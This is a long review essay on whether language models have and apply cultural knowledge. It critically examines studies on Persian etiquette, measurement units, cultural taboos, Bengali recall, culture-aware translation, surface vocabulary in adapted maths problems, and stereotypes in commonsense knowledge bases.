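| Accuracy (%) | Facts | Situations | Accepts correct behaviour | Rejects violations | Average on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 87 | 66 | 92 | 31 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 53 | 63 | 73 | 68.0 |
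| Dorna2 8B | 73 | 54 | 91 | 30 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 73 | 48 | 84 | 19 | 51.5 |
| All seven models | 76.7 | 55.4 | 77.9 | 40.3 | 59.1 |

Accuracy was 21 points lower on situations than on facts. Sakhaeirad and colleagues take this as evidence that models can retrieve facts about Persian culture but struggle to apply them. However, the two sets of questions concern different facts. In one situation, a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, and the model has to choose the reason. The right answer is that melon is a "cold" food in traditional Persian medicine, and one wrong answer is that it's a "hot" food. A model that chooses wrongly may not know how the tradition classifies melon, even if it knows about pomegranates. The 21-point gap therefore combines failures to use knowledge with gaps in knowledge and differences in difficulty.

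The pairs are better evidence because both versions depend on the same rule. Most models accepted correct behaviour readily but failed to reject violations. For taarof, Sakhaeirad and colleagues report that models approved of both a guest who refuses twice and one who accepts immediately. A model that had the rule and applied it would have rejected the second. The models may instead have responded to the word "taarof" and a polite scene.

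Dorna2 is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Persian news, literature, social media and web text, which makes it especially relevant to knowledge injection. After this training, the share of violations the model rejected fell from 73% to 30%, but the share of correct behaviour it accepted rose from 63% to 91%, so its average on the pairs fell by only 7.5 points. Most of the change came from the model answering yes more often, although Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that the training damaged its reasoning.

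They suspect this happens because Persian texts usually mention traditions with approval, so the model learns to associate whatever sounds traditional with approval. They didn't test this explanation. If it's right, cultural knowledge bases could have the same effect, since nearly all their assertions describe people following a custom. A training set might also need examples of people breaking customs, like the contrasting examples that helped O'Neill and colleagues' model draw conclusions from invented facts.

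The researchers wrote and reviewed all the questions themselves, and no outside group checked the answers. Some Iranians might find a warm greeting from a seat perfectly acceptable. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and newer versions have replaced them. The results don't show whether a large current model would fail to notice that a guest had accepted too soon.

### Acting on it unprompted

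Taarof is a difficult subject for testing whether a model uses cultural knowledge unprompted, because a reasonable answer depends on the people involved. Units of measurement are simpler. A temperature should be given in Fahrenheit to an American and in Celsius to someone in France, and this is so widely documented that a model has very likely stored it.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built a dataset of conversations around this idea, called CAPRI. In each conversation, a user from one of ten countries talks to a chatbot about a picture and incidentally gives one or two clues to their country, such as the format of a phone number or the name of a French online shop. The user then asks, for example, what temperature a thermometer in the picture shows. The researchers checked only whether the model used the right unit or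 currency, so misreading the thermometer did not count as an error. In a separate test, they asked the model which country the user was from.

With one clue, models identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two they were nearly always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. Even when the user wrote "I am from France", models named the country more reliably than they chose its units, though the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2. Prices were a particular problem because models tended to answer in dollars when they had no clues.

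Miao and colleagues then added an instruction to work out the user's background before answering. With this instruction, the best model in each family chose the right unit about as often as it identified the country, or more often. Step-by-step reasoning alone also helped, but less. The instruction contained no information about France or Celsius, so the model must already have had both facts and failed to combine them. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a model can have a cultural fact and not use it.

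Not every gap is necessarily of this kind. CAPRI covers some of the best-known differences between countries, and the instruction still left a large gap for the smaller Gemma and Qwen models. The original instructions also already asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background, so models might adapt even less in an ordinary chat. People don't always adapt either. Annotators who had lived in the relevant country used its units in 91% of conversations, but they switched to American units only 75% of the time when the clues pointed to an American user.

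CAPRI's models are the most recent in these studies and include Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, both from 2026, and Qwen3-VL from 2025. But most are small or built for speed, so a leading current model may not need the extra instruction.

### Breaking taboos that the model recognizes

Ignoring a taboo can cause offence, which makes it a more serious mistake than using the wrong unit. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* collects 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and uses three kinds of question about them. In China, for example, a green hat suggests that a man's wife has been unfaithful. A knowledge question asks whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. A "trap" question asks for help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. A third question changes the setting to Saudi Arabia, where a green hat is a fine gift,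 to check whether the model has become too cautious.

GPT-4o judged the answers to the trap questions. The table shows, for English, how often two models recognized a taboo and how often they respected it.

| Share of taboos (%) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized and respected | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Recognized but broken | 68.2 | 63.2 |
| Not recognized and broken | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Not recognized but respected | 1.2 | 3.0 |

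GPT-4o mini broke 71% of the taboos it recognized and 73% of those it didn't, so recognizing a taboo made almost no difference to its behaviour. But the table probably overstates how many taboos the model knew. It lists 95% as recognized, although GPT-4o mini answered only 76.1% of the knowledge questions correctly and could have guessed some of those answers.

One can estimate how much it really knew from its mistakes on harmless questions. Suppose the model knows a share k of the taboos, and otherwise calls a behaviour taboo as often as it does for harmless behaviour. If H is its accuracy on the knowledge questions and F is the share of harmless questions it gets wrong, then

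H = k + (1 − k)F, so k = (H − F) / (1 − F).

With H = 0.761 and F = 0.197, k is about 0.70, which means GPT-4o mini knew about 70 of every 100 taboos. It respected the taboo in about 29% of the trap questions. Even if it knew every taboo it respected, it broke at least 41 of every 70 it knew, or nearly 60%. The gap between knowing a taboo and respecting it therefore remains under a stricter definition of knowledge.

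These rates don't measure how often a model would offend someone in normal use. Annotators were told to delete trap questions that didn't make the model break the taboo, so the remaining ones are unusually effective. The definition of a violation was also broad. One sample trap asks for a short story about two people smoking together in a busy Spanish café, because Spain restricts smoking in public places. Writing that story wouldn't offend many Spaniards. GPT-4o also counted answers as violations if they avoided the harmful request but didn't point out the trap.

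Greater general ability didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, broke the taboo in 87.0% of the English trap questions, more often than GPT-4o mini. It was also among the least likely to call harmless behaviour taboo, so it may comply more readily with any request. Newer versions have replaced all the main models in this study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Where the facts still seem to be missing

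Gemma 3 12B, the best model on the English knowledge questions, still got 23% of them wrong, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models evidently lack some facts about taboos or have trouble retrieving them.

It's less clear which countries have the largest gaps. The researchers found that three models of the same size did best on English-speaking countries, Protestant and Catholic Europe, and countries with a Confucian tradition, and worse on Orthodox Europe and on West and South Asia. The country averages across all the tested models don't fit this pattern well. In English, accuracy was 75.5% for Iran and 74.4% for Saudi Arabia, but 63.2% for the United States, 58.3% for Spain and 53.0% for Hungary.

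This doesn't mean that models know more about Iran than about the United States. The taboos came mostly from travel sites and cultural guides, which may warn visitors about Iran's rules more clearly than about American ones. A taboo that nobody has described online can't appear in the test, so the test probably underestimates how much knowledge models lack about poorly documented cultures.

In *From Facts to Folklore*, Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025) tested recall more directly in Bengali, a language with over 250 million speakers. They took 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia and had another language model write a question about each term based on its article. The questions had no answer options, so the models being tested couldn't answer by elimination. Each model answered both with and without the relevant Wikipedia text in the prompt.

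| Correct answers (%) | Question only | With the Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.1 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Saba | 29.6 | 78.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 27.0 | 85.6 |

Every model scored much higher with the text, but the text contained the answer, so the second column mainly measures reading comprehension. Mistral Small had the lowest score without the text and the highest with it. As in Poulenard and colleagues' Latin American test, the right text was always available, here because the researchers supplied it.

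Accuracy without the text rose with the number of people who had read the Wikipedia page, as one would expect if facts are missing because little is written about them. Results also varied by subject. GPT-4o correctly answered 51.5% of the food questions and 41.6% of the religion questions, but only 24.0% of the entertainment questions, which may well depend more on the names of people and works than on customs. So a low score on "Bengali culture" doesn't necessarily mean a model would be equally bad at advising someone about a Bengali meal.

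Even a failure to recall a fact doesn't prove that the model lacks it, as Jang and colleagues' invented capitals showed. Chowdhury and colleagues' scoring could also miss correct answers, because it required the exact term and would reject a different spelling. A stronger test would ask for the same fact in several ways and in more than one language. If a model failed every time, it would probably lack the fact. All six Bengali models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may have filled some of these gaps.

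### Writing down the knowledge before using it

CAPRI's extra instruction made the model state something it knew before answering. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tried a similar remedy for translation. Their test sentences contain culture-specific terms and come from classic novels in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. One such term is the Chinese *niangjia*, which means a married woman's birth family. Translating it only as "her family" leaves the reader unsure which family must carry out a customary duty.

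Yuan and colleagues tested what a model knew by having it choose the best of four possible translations of each term in context. They then looked at the same model's translation of the whole sentence, which another model scored from 1 to 7. When Qwen2.5 72B had chosen correctly for every term in a sentence, its translation averaged 5.11 for conveying the author's meaning, compared with 4.52 otherwise. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 4.01 and 3.23. Sentence difficulty may partly explain these differences, because a harder sentence would make both wrong choices and poor translations more likely.

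Some translations scored low even when the model had chosen the correct option for the same term. This is some evidence that the model failed to use what it knew, but it doesn't fully establish that the model knew the term, since a model can choose correctly among four options by guessing or elimination, as the Igbo results suggest.

The proposed remedy has two stages:

1. The model lists the culture-specific terms in the sentence, explains each one and recommends a translation.
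2. The model receives this list along with the sentence and writes the final translation.

For *niangjia*, the first stage might produce a note that the word means the wife's parents and siblings, not her husband's family. The second stage then receives this note. In a preliminary experiment on several models, the two-stage method produced translations that were more accurate in meaning and handled cultural terms better. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models had failed earlier partly because they did not activate knowledge they already had.

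The method adds no outside facts, so this conclusion is reasonable, but some of the improvement may come from giving the model more time to work on the sentence. In the same study, turning on the built-in reasoning mode of four Qwen3 models raised their average scores by 0.09 to 0.18 points, with no special instructions about culture. Having the model write notes of the same length about grammar before translating could separate these effects. The multiple-choice test used models from the Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 families, which are now well out of date. Current models often reason before they answer, so they may already do some of this without being told.

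Fine-tuning can teach a similar habit. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* trained Qwen3 8B on survey answers about values and on replies to trap questions. The replies refuse the request, explain the taboo and suggest an alternative, such as a hat in another colour. After training, the model recognized and respected 75.3% of taboos in English, up from 28.9%, and the share it recognized but broke fell from 63.2% to 21.8%. However, the test for excessive caution consisted of yes-or-no questions, so it wouldn't show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests for gift ideas.

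For taarof, which English sources describe in some detail, a reminder to consider the visitor's background may be enough for a model to suggest offering the tea again. An Igbo proverb is a harder case. When models explained Igbo customs in English, the linguist classed 93% of their answers as mainly invented. If such a model wrote out the relevant facts before answering, it would often write false ones and base its answer on them. A knowledge base could replace these with an entry that native speakers had checked. The system would need some way to tell when the model's own facts are unreliable, because the nearest entry can be less useful than the model's existing knowledge, as in NORMCRAFT.

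## When has a model learned only the vocabulary of a culture?

Suppose a teacher in Karachi wants to adapt a mathematics problem in which Emma finds 12 eggs in an Easter egg hunt and her brother finds 8. A language model could replace Emma with Ayesha and Easter with Eid al-Fitr, the festival that ends the Muslim month of fasting, but leave the children hunting for eggs. It could instead have Ayesha receive 12 banknotes and her brother 8, since older relatives in Pakistan give children money on Eid. Both versions use the right names, but only the second requires knowing what happens on Eid.

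A culture's surface vocabulary is the set of words that mark it, such as personal names and the names of dishes and festivals. A model that has learned only these words can still connect "Eid" with "Pakistan", and its text may look well informed to anyone who doesn't know the practices behind them, which makes the failure harder to notice than plain ignorance. Knowledge injection is especially prone to this failure because cultural knowledge bases consist largely of short sentences that put such words side by side.

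### What a model can learn from a short assertion

Bhatia and Shwartz trained their model to restore missing words. Such a model could fill in "wears red" in CANDLE's sentence about Chinese brides by learning what brides in China do, or by learning that "red" tends to appear near "Chinese", "bride" and "wedding". Training rewards both equally. The difference shows only later, for instance when someone asks which colour a guest should avoid so as not to compete with the bride. GD-COMET's inferences about a Dutch baby would have suited any meal, so they don't show which of the two it had learned.

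Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used invented facts to separate learning a fact from learning which words occur together. One example was that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on ten differently worded direct statements of each fact, and another on texts that only implied the facts. With real cities, an indirect text would say that London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. All three cities appear equally often with "France", so the model can't learn which one is the capital from co-occurrence alone.

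| Question | Accuracy after direct statements (%) | Accuracy after indirect texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Which runs faster, Copperton's famous animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

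Someone who asked only the simple question would have concluded that both copies had learned the facts perfectly. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, had the same problem, scoring 35.0% on the two-step question after training on direct statements.

Zhang and colleagues also used a check that needs no reasoning at all. They compared the probability of the right word after a true statement and after its negation:

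N = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not").

If the model has learned the fact, N is well above 1. After training on direct statements, N was close to 1, so the model was about as likely to write "Copperton" when the sentence denied the fact as when it affirmed it.

These models learned to predict the next word, whereas Bhatia and Shwartz's model learned to restore missing words and was then trained further on if-then inferences, so the result may not fully carry over. The ten sentences per fact were also all plain statements. O'Neill and colleagues got better results from rewordings mixed with questions, so the problem may be the use of statements alone more than the shortness of the facts. Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals also suggests this. After they taught a model the capitals only as statements, its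 accuracy was 2% when just one of the training sentence's last words came right before the answer and 97% when four did.

A wrong answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model has learned only an association, though. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that were new to the models. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. The researchers then copied a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another. This added no outside information, yet accuracy on the chained questions rose to between 18 and 54%.

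They chose the layers that worked best, which inflates these figures. But a training method based on the same idea, with one fixed pair of layers per model, nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on chained questions, so some of the missing answers were evidently already in the model. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model's answers depend on familiar wording, but not that it has stored nothing more.

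### Eggs on Eid and unrolled jalebis

The Eid egg hunt is a real example from *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026), which gave 60 English mathematics problems to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt told each model to act as a primary-school teacher in a given country, translate the problem and adapt it to the students' culture. The seven target languages were Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali for pupils in India, Sindhi and Urdu for pupils in Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for pupils in Italy. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an "egg search competition on Eid".

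Suchdev and Lovato traced 6,489 items, such as names, foods and places, from the English problems into the translations. For each kind of item they calculated

balance = P(replaced with a local equivalent) − P(kept),

which runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.94 for names of currencies, 0.92 for people's names and 0.79 for foods, but −0.13 for activities and −0.90 for life events such as weddings. They conclude that the models concentrate on the surface.

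The scores alone don't establish that a model has learned only a culture's vocabulary. Pakistanis have weddings too, so keeping a wedding is often right, and the labels record what changed but not whether the result fits the culture. Keeping the original activity can also be right in a mathematics problem, since changing it can change the calculation. The egg hunt is clearer evidence, but Suchdev and Lovato don't report how often such mistakes occurred.

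In the Bengali translations, 77 of 101 currency items were in taka, the currency of Bangladesh, although the prompt said that the students lived in India. The Hindi translations always used rupees. One would expect this from a model that relies on which words often appear together, as "Bengali" and "taka" do.

The replacements were repetitive as well. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety by entropy,

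H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of items with the value i. For people's names it fell by 2.64 bits on average, which is like choosing from about a sixth as many names. Any one problem can look suitably local while a class that works through all 60 meets the same few children again and again.

*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) had seven open models adapt American mathematics problems for India. It scored the adaptations by counting the local words in them, using a list of 8,817 foods, festivals, names and other items from all of India's states and territories. A model that replaces muffins, Christmas and beer with paratha, Diwali and ginseng scores two thirds, because ginseng isn't on the list. Five people from different parts of India also rated 50 adaptations from each model for cultural relevance. The table shows four of the models.

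| Model | Share of replacements exactly matching the list | Human rating (0–5) | Rating by a Llama judge (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 2.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.86 | 2.32 | 3.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 2.53 | 3.24 |

Of the seven models, Llama 3.2 1B had the highest share of words on the list and the lowest human rating. It is a very small model and may have written poor text, so its rating isn't only about culture. The list score can't detect poor writing because it covers only the words a model changed. A model that changes Billy to Rohan and nothing else gets a perfect score.

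In one problem, two children compete to unroll and eat fruit roll-ups. Mistral 7B replaced the roll-ups with jalebis but still had the children unroll them, although jalebis are crisp fried spirals soaked in syrup. In another, Billy, who sells DVDs on a Tuesday, became Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. Sahoo and colleagues object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection with Diwali. A deeper adaptation would pair a festival with something people do at that festival, such as visiting the decorated temporary shrines during Durga Puja in Bengal.

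They discuss only a handful of outputs in this way, and their marking isn't always convincing. They mark Gemma 2 9B down for leaving Tuesday unchanged, but Tuesday doesn't need adapting for India. Adding Diwali to a problem about selling CDs arguably made it worse.

### Noticing a local word and misreading it

In standard Mandarin, 踢球 means "to play football". In the coffee shops of Singapore and Malaysia, it can also mean a cup of Milo, a chocolate malt drink. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,607 multiple-choice questions about such expressions in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In one, a person remembers enjoying a 踢球 at the coffee shop as a child, and the model must identify the reply that misunderstands the expression. The correct choice is the reply that it was naughty to play football in there.

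Eleven models averaged 60.9% on the questions about Taiwan and 31.5% on those about Singapore. People scored 83.4% and 79.5%, so the questions about Singapore weren't much harder for them. The best model on Singapore, GPT-5.1, scored 57.7%.

To find out where the models go wrong, Zheng and colleagues measured GLM-4 32B's attention to the regional words, which is how much weight the model gives them when it processes the text. They analysed four regions, leaving out Hong Kong. Singapore had the highest attention in the final layer, yet the model gave the right answers there an average probability of only 7.5%. When it got a Singaporean question wrong, it explained the local terms correctly only 40% of the time. The model seems to give the local words weight without having learned their local meaning. Attention is weak evidence for this, because a word may attract it simply because it is rare,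 and Zheng and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational.

The breakdown of errors bears more directly on the difference between knowing a culture's words and knowing its practices. A judge model sorted three models' mistakes into misunderstood terms, wrong inferences about social life, and other errors. Multiplying each category's share of a model's mistakes by that model's error rate gives the percentage of all questions the model failed for that reason.

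| Share of all questions (%) | SeaLLMs 7B | GLM-4 32B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed through a misunderstood term | 39 | 21 | 23 |
| Failed through a wrong social inference | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The two stronger models misunderstood far fewer terms but made at least as many wrong social inferences. One conversation that led to a wrong inference, about a medical appointment in Hong Kong, contains no unusual words but requires knowing how public and private healthcare differ there. This pattern suggests that a model can learn a region's words without getting better at reasoning about its social life. But a stronger model may also get past the difficult word in a question and then fail on the situation, which would move the mistake from the upper row to the lower one. A comparison using three models and an automated judge can't rule this out.

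### How much is left without the names

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, removed some of the surface vocabulary and measured what remained. They analysed 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations. From the stories and reports they extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as "Thanksgiving", "Quartier Latin" and the Chinese for "Eight Treasure Duck". Another model rated how relevant each marker was to each of the three language communities. The ratings were always highest for the community of the source language, which looks like good evidence of cultural grounding.

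A simple classifier trained to guess the source language from a marker was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after translation with the names also masked. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

Most of the drop after translation is unsurprising, since Chinese characters reveal their language at once. The effect of masking is more informative. If a is the accuracy with the names, a′ the accuracy without them and c the accuracy from guessing, the share of the signal that survives is

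S = (a′ − c) / (a − c).

Here S = (55.8 − 33.3) / (72.1 − 33.3) = 0.58, so names accounted for roughly two fifths of what the classifier could still use after translation.

The remaining 58% isn't necessarily deeper knowledge, because dishes and festivals are surface vocabulary too. A classifier can label duck with eight treasures as probably not French. Feng and colleagues also tested single markers, not whole stories, so they couldn't measure whether characters behave differently in Chinese and French stories. Only 6.6% of the stories and news reports contained any marker they counted.

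### Tests that words alone won't pass

Researchers can also apply this masking to whole stories. They have the model write about a day in a particular place, mask every name, dish and festival, and ask people from several countries where the story is set. If the plot reflects local life, people who know the place should still recognize it. Testing the same knowledge with questions takes less effort. The question below is about eidi, the Pakistani custom of giving children money on Eid, and has several versions that remove or rearrange the familiar words.

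| Version | What the model receives | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named custom | What do older relatives in Pakistan usually give children on Eid al-Fitr? | Money, called eidi |
| Described without its name | A month of fasting ended last night. A girl puts on new clothes and visits her grandfather, who has laid out some new banknotes. What will he probably do with them? | Give her one or more of them |
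| Same words, usual practice | On Eid in Lahore, Ayesha asks her grandfather for eidi, and he gives her 500 rupees. Is this how the custom usually works? | Yes |
| Same words, changed practice | On Eid in Lahore, Ayesha's grandfather asks her for eidi, and she gives him 500 rupees. Is this how the custom usually works? | No, the money normally goes from older to younger relatives |
| Consequence | A few days before Eid, a man in Lahore with eleven nieces and nephews asks his bank for small new notes. Why? | He is going to give them to the children |
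| Masked story | Write a short story about a ten-year-old in Lahore on Eid. (The researcher then masks the names, the dishes and the festival.) | The child still does things that people do on Eid, such as comparing gifts of money with her cousins |

A model that has learned only that "eidi", "Eid" and "Lahore" belong together will probably pass the named version and accept both exchanges between Ayesha and her grandfather. Models often fail to reject violations of a custom, so the two exchanges should count as one question that the model passes only if it judges both correctly. Guessing would then succeed a quarter of the time. In the masked story, a child who hunts for painted eggs shows that the model has learned only the vocabulary, even when every name is right.

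Some versions may be too easy. Anyone might guess that a grandfather with banknotes will give some to a visiting child. To check this, the researcher can remove the sentence about fasting and the new clothes. If the model gives the same answer with the same confidence, the described version isn't testing knowledge of Eid. People who don't know the custom should also try the questions, since any they can answer by common sense are a poor test of cultural knowledge.

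Eidi is well documented, so a model may pass every version because of its pretraining. Testing what a knowledge base added requires a control arm and customs that the original model gets wrong. If the model trained on the knowledge base beats the control arm only on the named versions, it has mostly learned words. If it also does better on the described, changed and consequence versions, it has learned to apply the custom.

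Researchers who can see an open model's probabilities can easily add Zhang and colleagues' negation check. They would compare the probability of "red" after "Brides in China traditionally wear" with its probability after "Brides in China traditionally do not wear". The ratio of the first to the second should rise with training if the model has learned the custom, and stay near 1 if it has learned only to associate Chinese brides with red.

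### Is culture a list of facts at all?

An anthropologist might object that even these tests treat culture as a set of facts with right answers. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* and argue that most reduce culture to knowledge, such as which foods people eat, or to preferences that a survey can record. Anthropologists study culture as something that people do, interpret and argue about, and that changes as they do. On this view, benchmarks go wrong when they equate countries with cultures, use a few annotators to represent a whole group, treat the majority's answer as the truth, or remove a norm from the situation that gives it meaning.

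*Culture in the Code* (2026) explains what gets lost with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A wink and a twitch are the same eyelid movement, so a "thin" description, which records only the movement, doesn't distinguish them. A "thick" description, a term the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made central to his field, also includes what the movement means to the people involved. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) applies the idea to language models and calls for "thick outputs" that are correct on the surface and also convey these meanings.

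The Eid item is vulnerable to this objection. A grandfather who holds out his hand and solemnly asks a ten-year-old girl for eidi may well be joking, and the joke works because both of them know the custom. The answer "no, the money normally goes from older to younger relatives" is correct, but it does not account for the joke. A better test would describe the grandfather's expression and ask why the girl laughs.

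AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that researchers write scenarios with members of the community, keep disagreements in the data and observe models in longer interactions. This advice is sensible, and much of it would improve knowledge bases as well as tests. But their position paper offers no evidence that a model built or tested this way serves anyone better. The survey is also careless in places. For example, it lists CoCo-LM, a method for pretraining language models, as a benchmark.

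Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, go further and argue that collecting cultural knowledge is the wrong goal. They extend a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. In their version, the octopus has learned to imitate the messages of two pairs of friends, each pair with its own shared history. Then a third pair arrives, and the octopus has learned nothing about how they talk. There will always be another pair, because a culture can be any combination of traits such as region, religion, age and occupation, and because cultures change. The octopus does best if it notices that the newcomers are different, keeps the conversation going and learns quickly from what they write.

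In a language model, this would mean knowing that customs vary, saying what it is unsure of and asking the user. Saha and colleagues propose a measure for the first of these. A model should be uncertain which side people drive on when a question names no country, and become more certain when it names one. If H is the entropy of the model's answer, then

Δ = H(no country named) − H(country named)

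should be positive. They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with the 25 questions in GeoMLAMA. Δ was positive for only 48% of the questions about the United States and India, 40% for China and Kenya, and 24% for Iran. Naming Iran therefore usually failed to make the model more certain.

The demonstration is small and uses one old model. Another weakness is that Δ rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, so a model that had only learned to link "Kenya" with one of the options would score well, as it could on a test of facts.

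The best reply to these objections is that a model needs the vocabulary. In RegioZH, misunderstood terms were the largest group of errors for all three models whose errors Zheng and colleagues analysed. If a model interprets a conversation about a coffee shop as one about football, it can't infer what a Singaporean remembers about the shop. Asking the user is no substitute, because a model without the information that refusing tea might be polite has no reason to ask whether the guest would like some after all.

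Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, take a similar view of literature, treating breadth of knowledge and depth of interpretation as complementary. In a story by Karen Blixen, an old woman reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares this to entering the "new Jerusalem". A reader has to recognize the phrase from the Book of Revelation before asking whether it hints at her approaching death, gently mocks her, or both. Hershcovich and colleagues suggest judging interpretations by how well the text supports them, which would allow for more than one good interpretation without accepting all of them.

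Vocabulary is also useful in itself. Sahoo and colleagues note that lists of culture-specific items can help translation systems, and Suchdev and Lovato think that models offer real support to teachers who have little time to adapt materials. A pupil in Karachi probably does find it easier to calculate with rupees than with dollars. But changing a word also changes what the text claims. Replacing Easter with Eid in the egg-hunt problem turns a true statement about what some children do into one she knows is false.

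## Does more cultural knowledge make a model less biased?

The argument that cultural knowledge bases reduce bias has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models are biased because they lack knowledge about some cultures.
2. A cultural knowledge base supplies that knowledge.
3. A model that has the knowledge uses it.
4. Adding a knowledge base therefore reduces bias.

The third premise needs qualifying because models often store knowledge of a custom without applying it. The other two premises also have problems, because a knowledge base can supply stereotypes along with facts, and a model can be biased even where its knowledge is good.

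### Stereotypes stored as common sense

ConceptNet links "lawyer" to "dishonest" in the same format that it uses to give a dog a tail. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how common such assertions are in ConceptNet and in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from websites. They gathered statements about 329 groups defined by origin, religion, gender or profession. They then hid each group's name and had two classifiers label the statements as positive, negative or neutral, one by emotional tone and the other by the regard shown for the group. For a group t, the negative score is

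O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t),

and the positive score has the same form. In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were positive or negative in tone, and 3.4% in regard. In GenericsKB the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%.

Mehrabi and colleagues count all of these as harmful overgeneralizations. That is too broad, since "teachers help children" is positive and harmless. The classifiers also made many mistakes. When the regard classifier labelled a statement as prejudiced, people agreed only about a third of the time, and the tone classifier missed more than half of the statements that people considered prejudiced. The percentages are therefore rough, but some individual examples are still bad. A version of COMET trained on ConceptNet generated the claims that Mexicans cause poverty and Muslims cause terrorism.

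The researchers then removed every assertion that either classifier had labelled positive or negative, and trained COMET again. People now rated 60.5% of its statements about the groups as neutral, up from 55.8%, but they accepted only 49.9% of its statements as valid, down from 55.8%. The share measured as neutral in tone hardly changed, from 62.6% to 63.2%. Even after the filtering, more than a third of COMET's statements about the groups were still positive or negative. Much of this probably came from the text used to pretrain the underlying model, and cleaning the knowledge base can't remove that.

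Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) collected stereotypes and cultural knowledge together in *StereoKG* because they found the boundary between the two unclear. They searched Reddit and Twitter for phrases such as "Why are Germans" and "Americans are so", covering five nationalities and five religious groups (counting atheists). A program turned the questions into statements, so a question about why the French are so elitist became the claim that they are elitist. This produced 4,722 entries.

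Three students, from Germany, India and Iran, rated 100 of the entries from 0 to 4 for how much they believed them, and the average was 1.36. Entries based on several similar posts averaged 1.56, compared with 1.17 for those based on one. Choosing entries that appear in several posts therefore helps somewhat, but people also repeat popular prejudices.

Deshpande and colleagues used the collection for intermediate training, as Bhatia and Shwartz later did with CANDLE. To test for "cultural awareness", Deshpande's team hid a word in each of 100 sentences from the collection and checked whether it was among the model's top five guesses. The score rose from 37% to between 41% and 49%, depending on the model and the form of the text. Since the test sentences came from the same collection as the training text, memorization could account for the gain. One test sentence describes Chinese toilets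 as dirty, so a model could also raise its score by learning an insult.

A reasonable motive for teaching a model stereotypes is that it has to recognize them to detect hate speech. But the gains on that task were within the margin of error, and the two datasets contained only 9 and 33 examples that depended on a stereotype or cultural knowledge.

### A practice and a person

Even an accurate cultural assertion can lead to stereotyping, because "people in X do Y" leaves out how many people do it. Suppose that 70% of households in one country take off their shoes indoors, compared with 20% in another. Knowing this helps a visitor to the first country, who can look for shoes by the door or ask. But someone who assumes that any given colleague from that country takes off her shoes at home will be wrong three times in ten. And if a model writes a hundred stories set there and every family removes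 its shoes, it has portrayed a common practice as universal.

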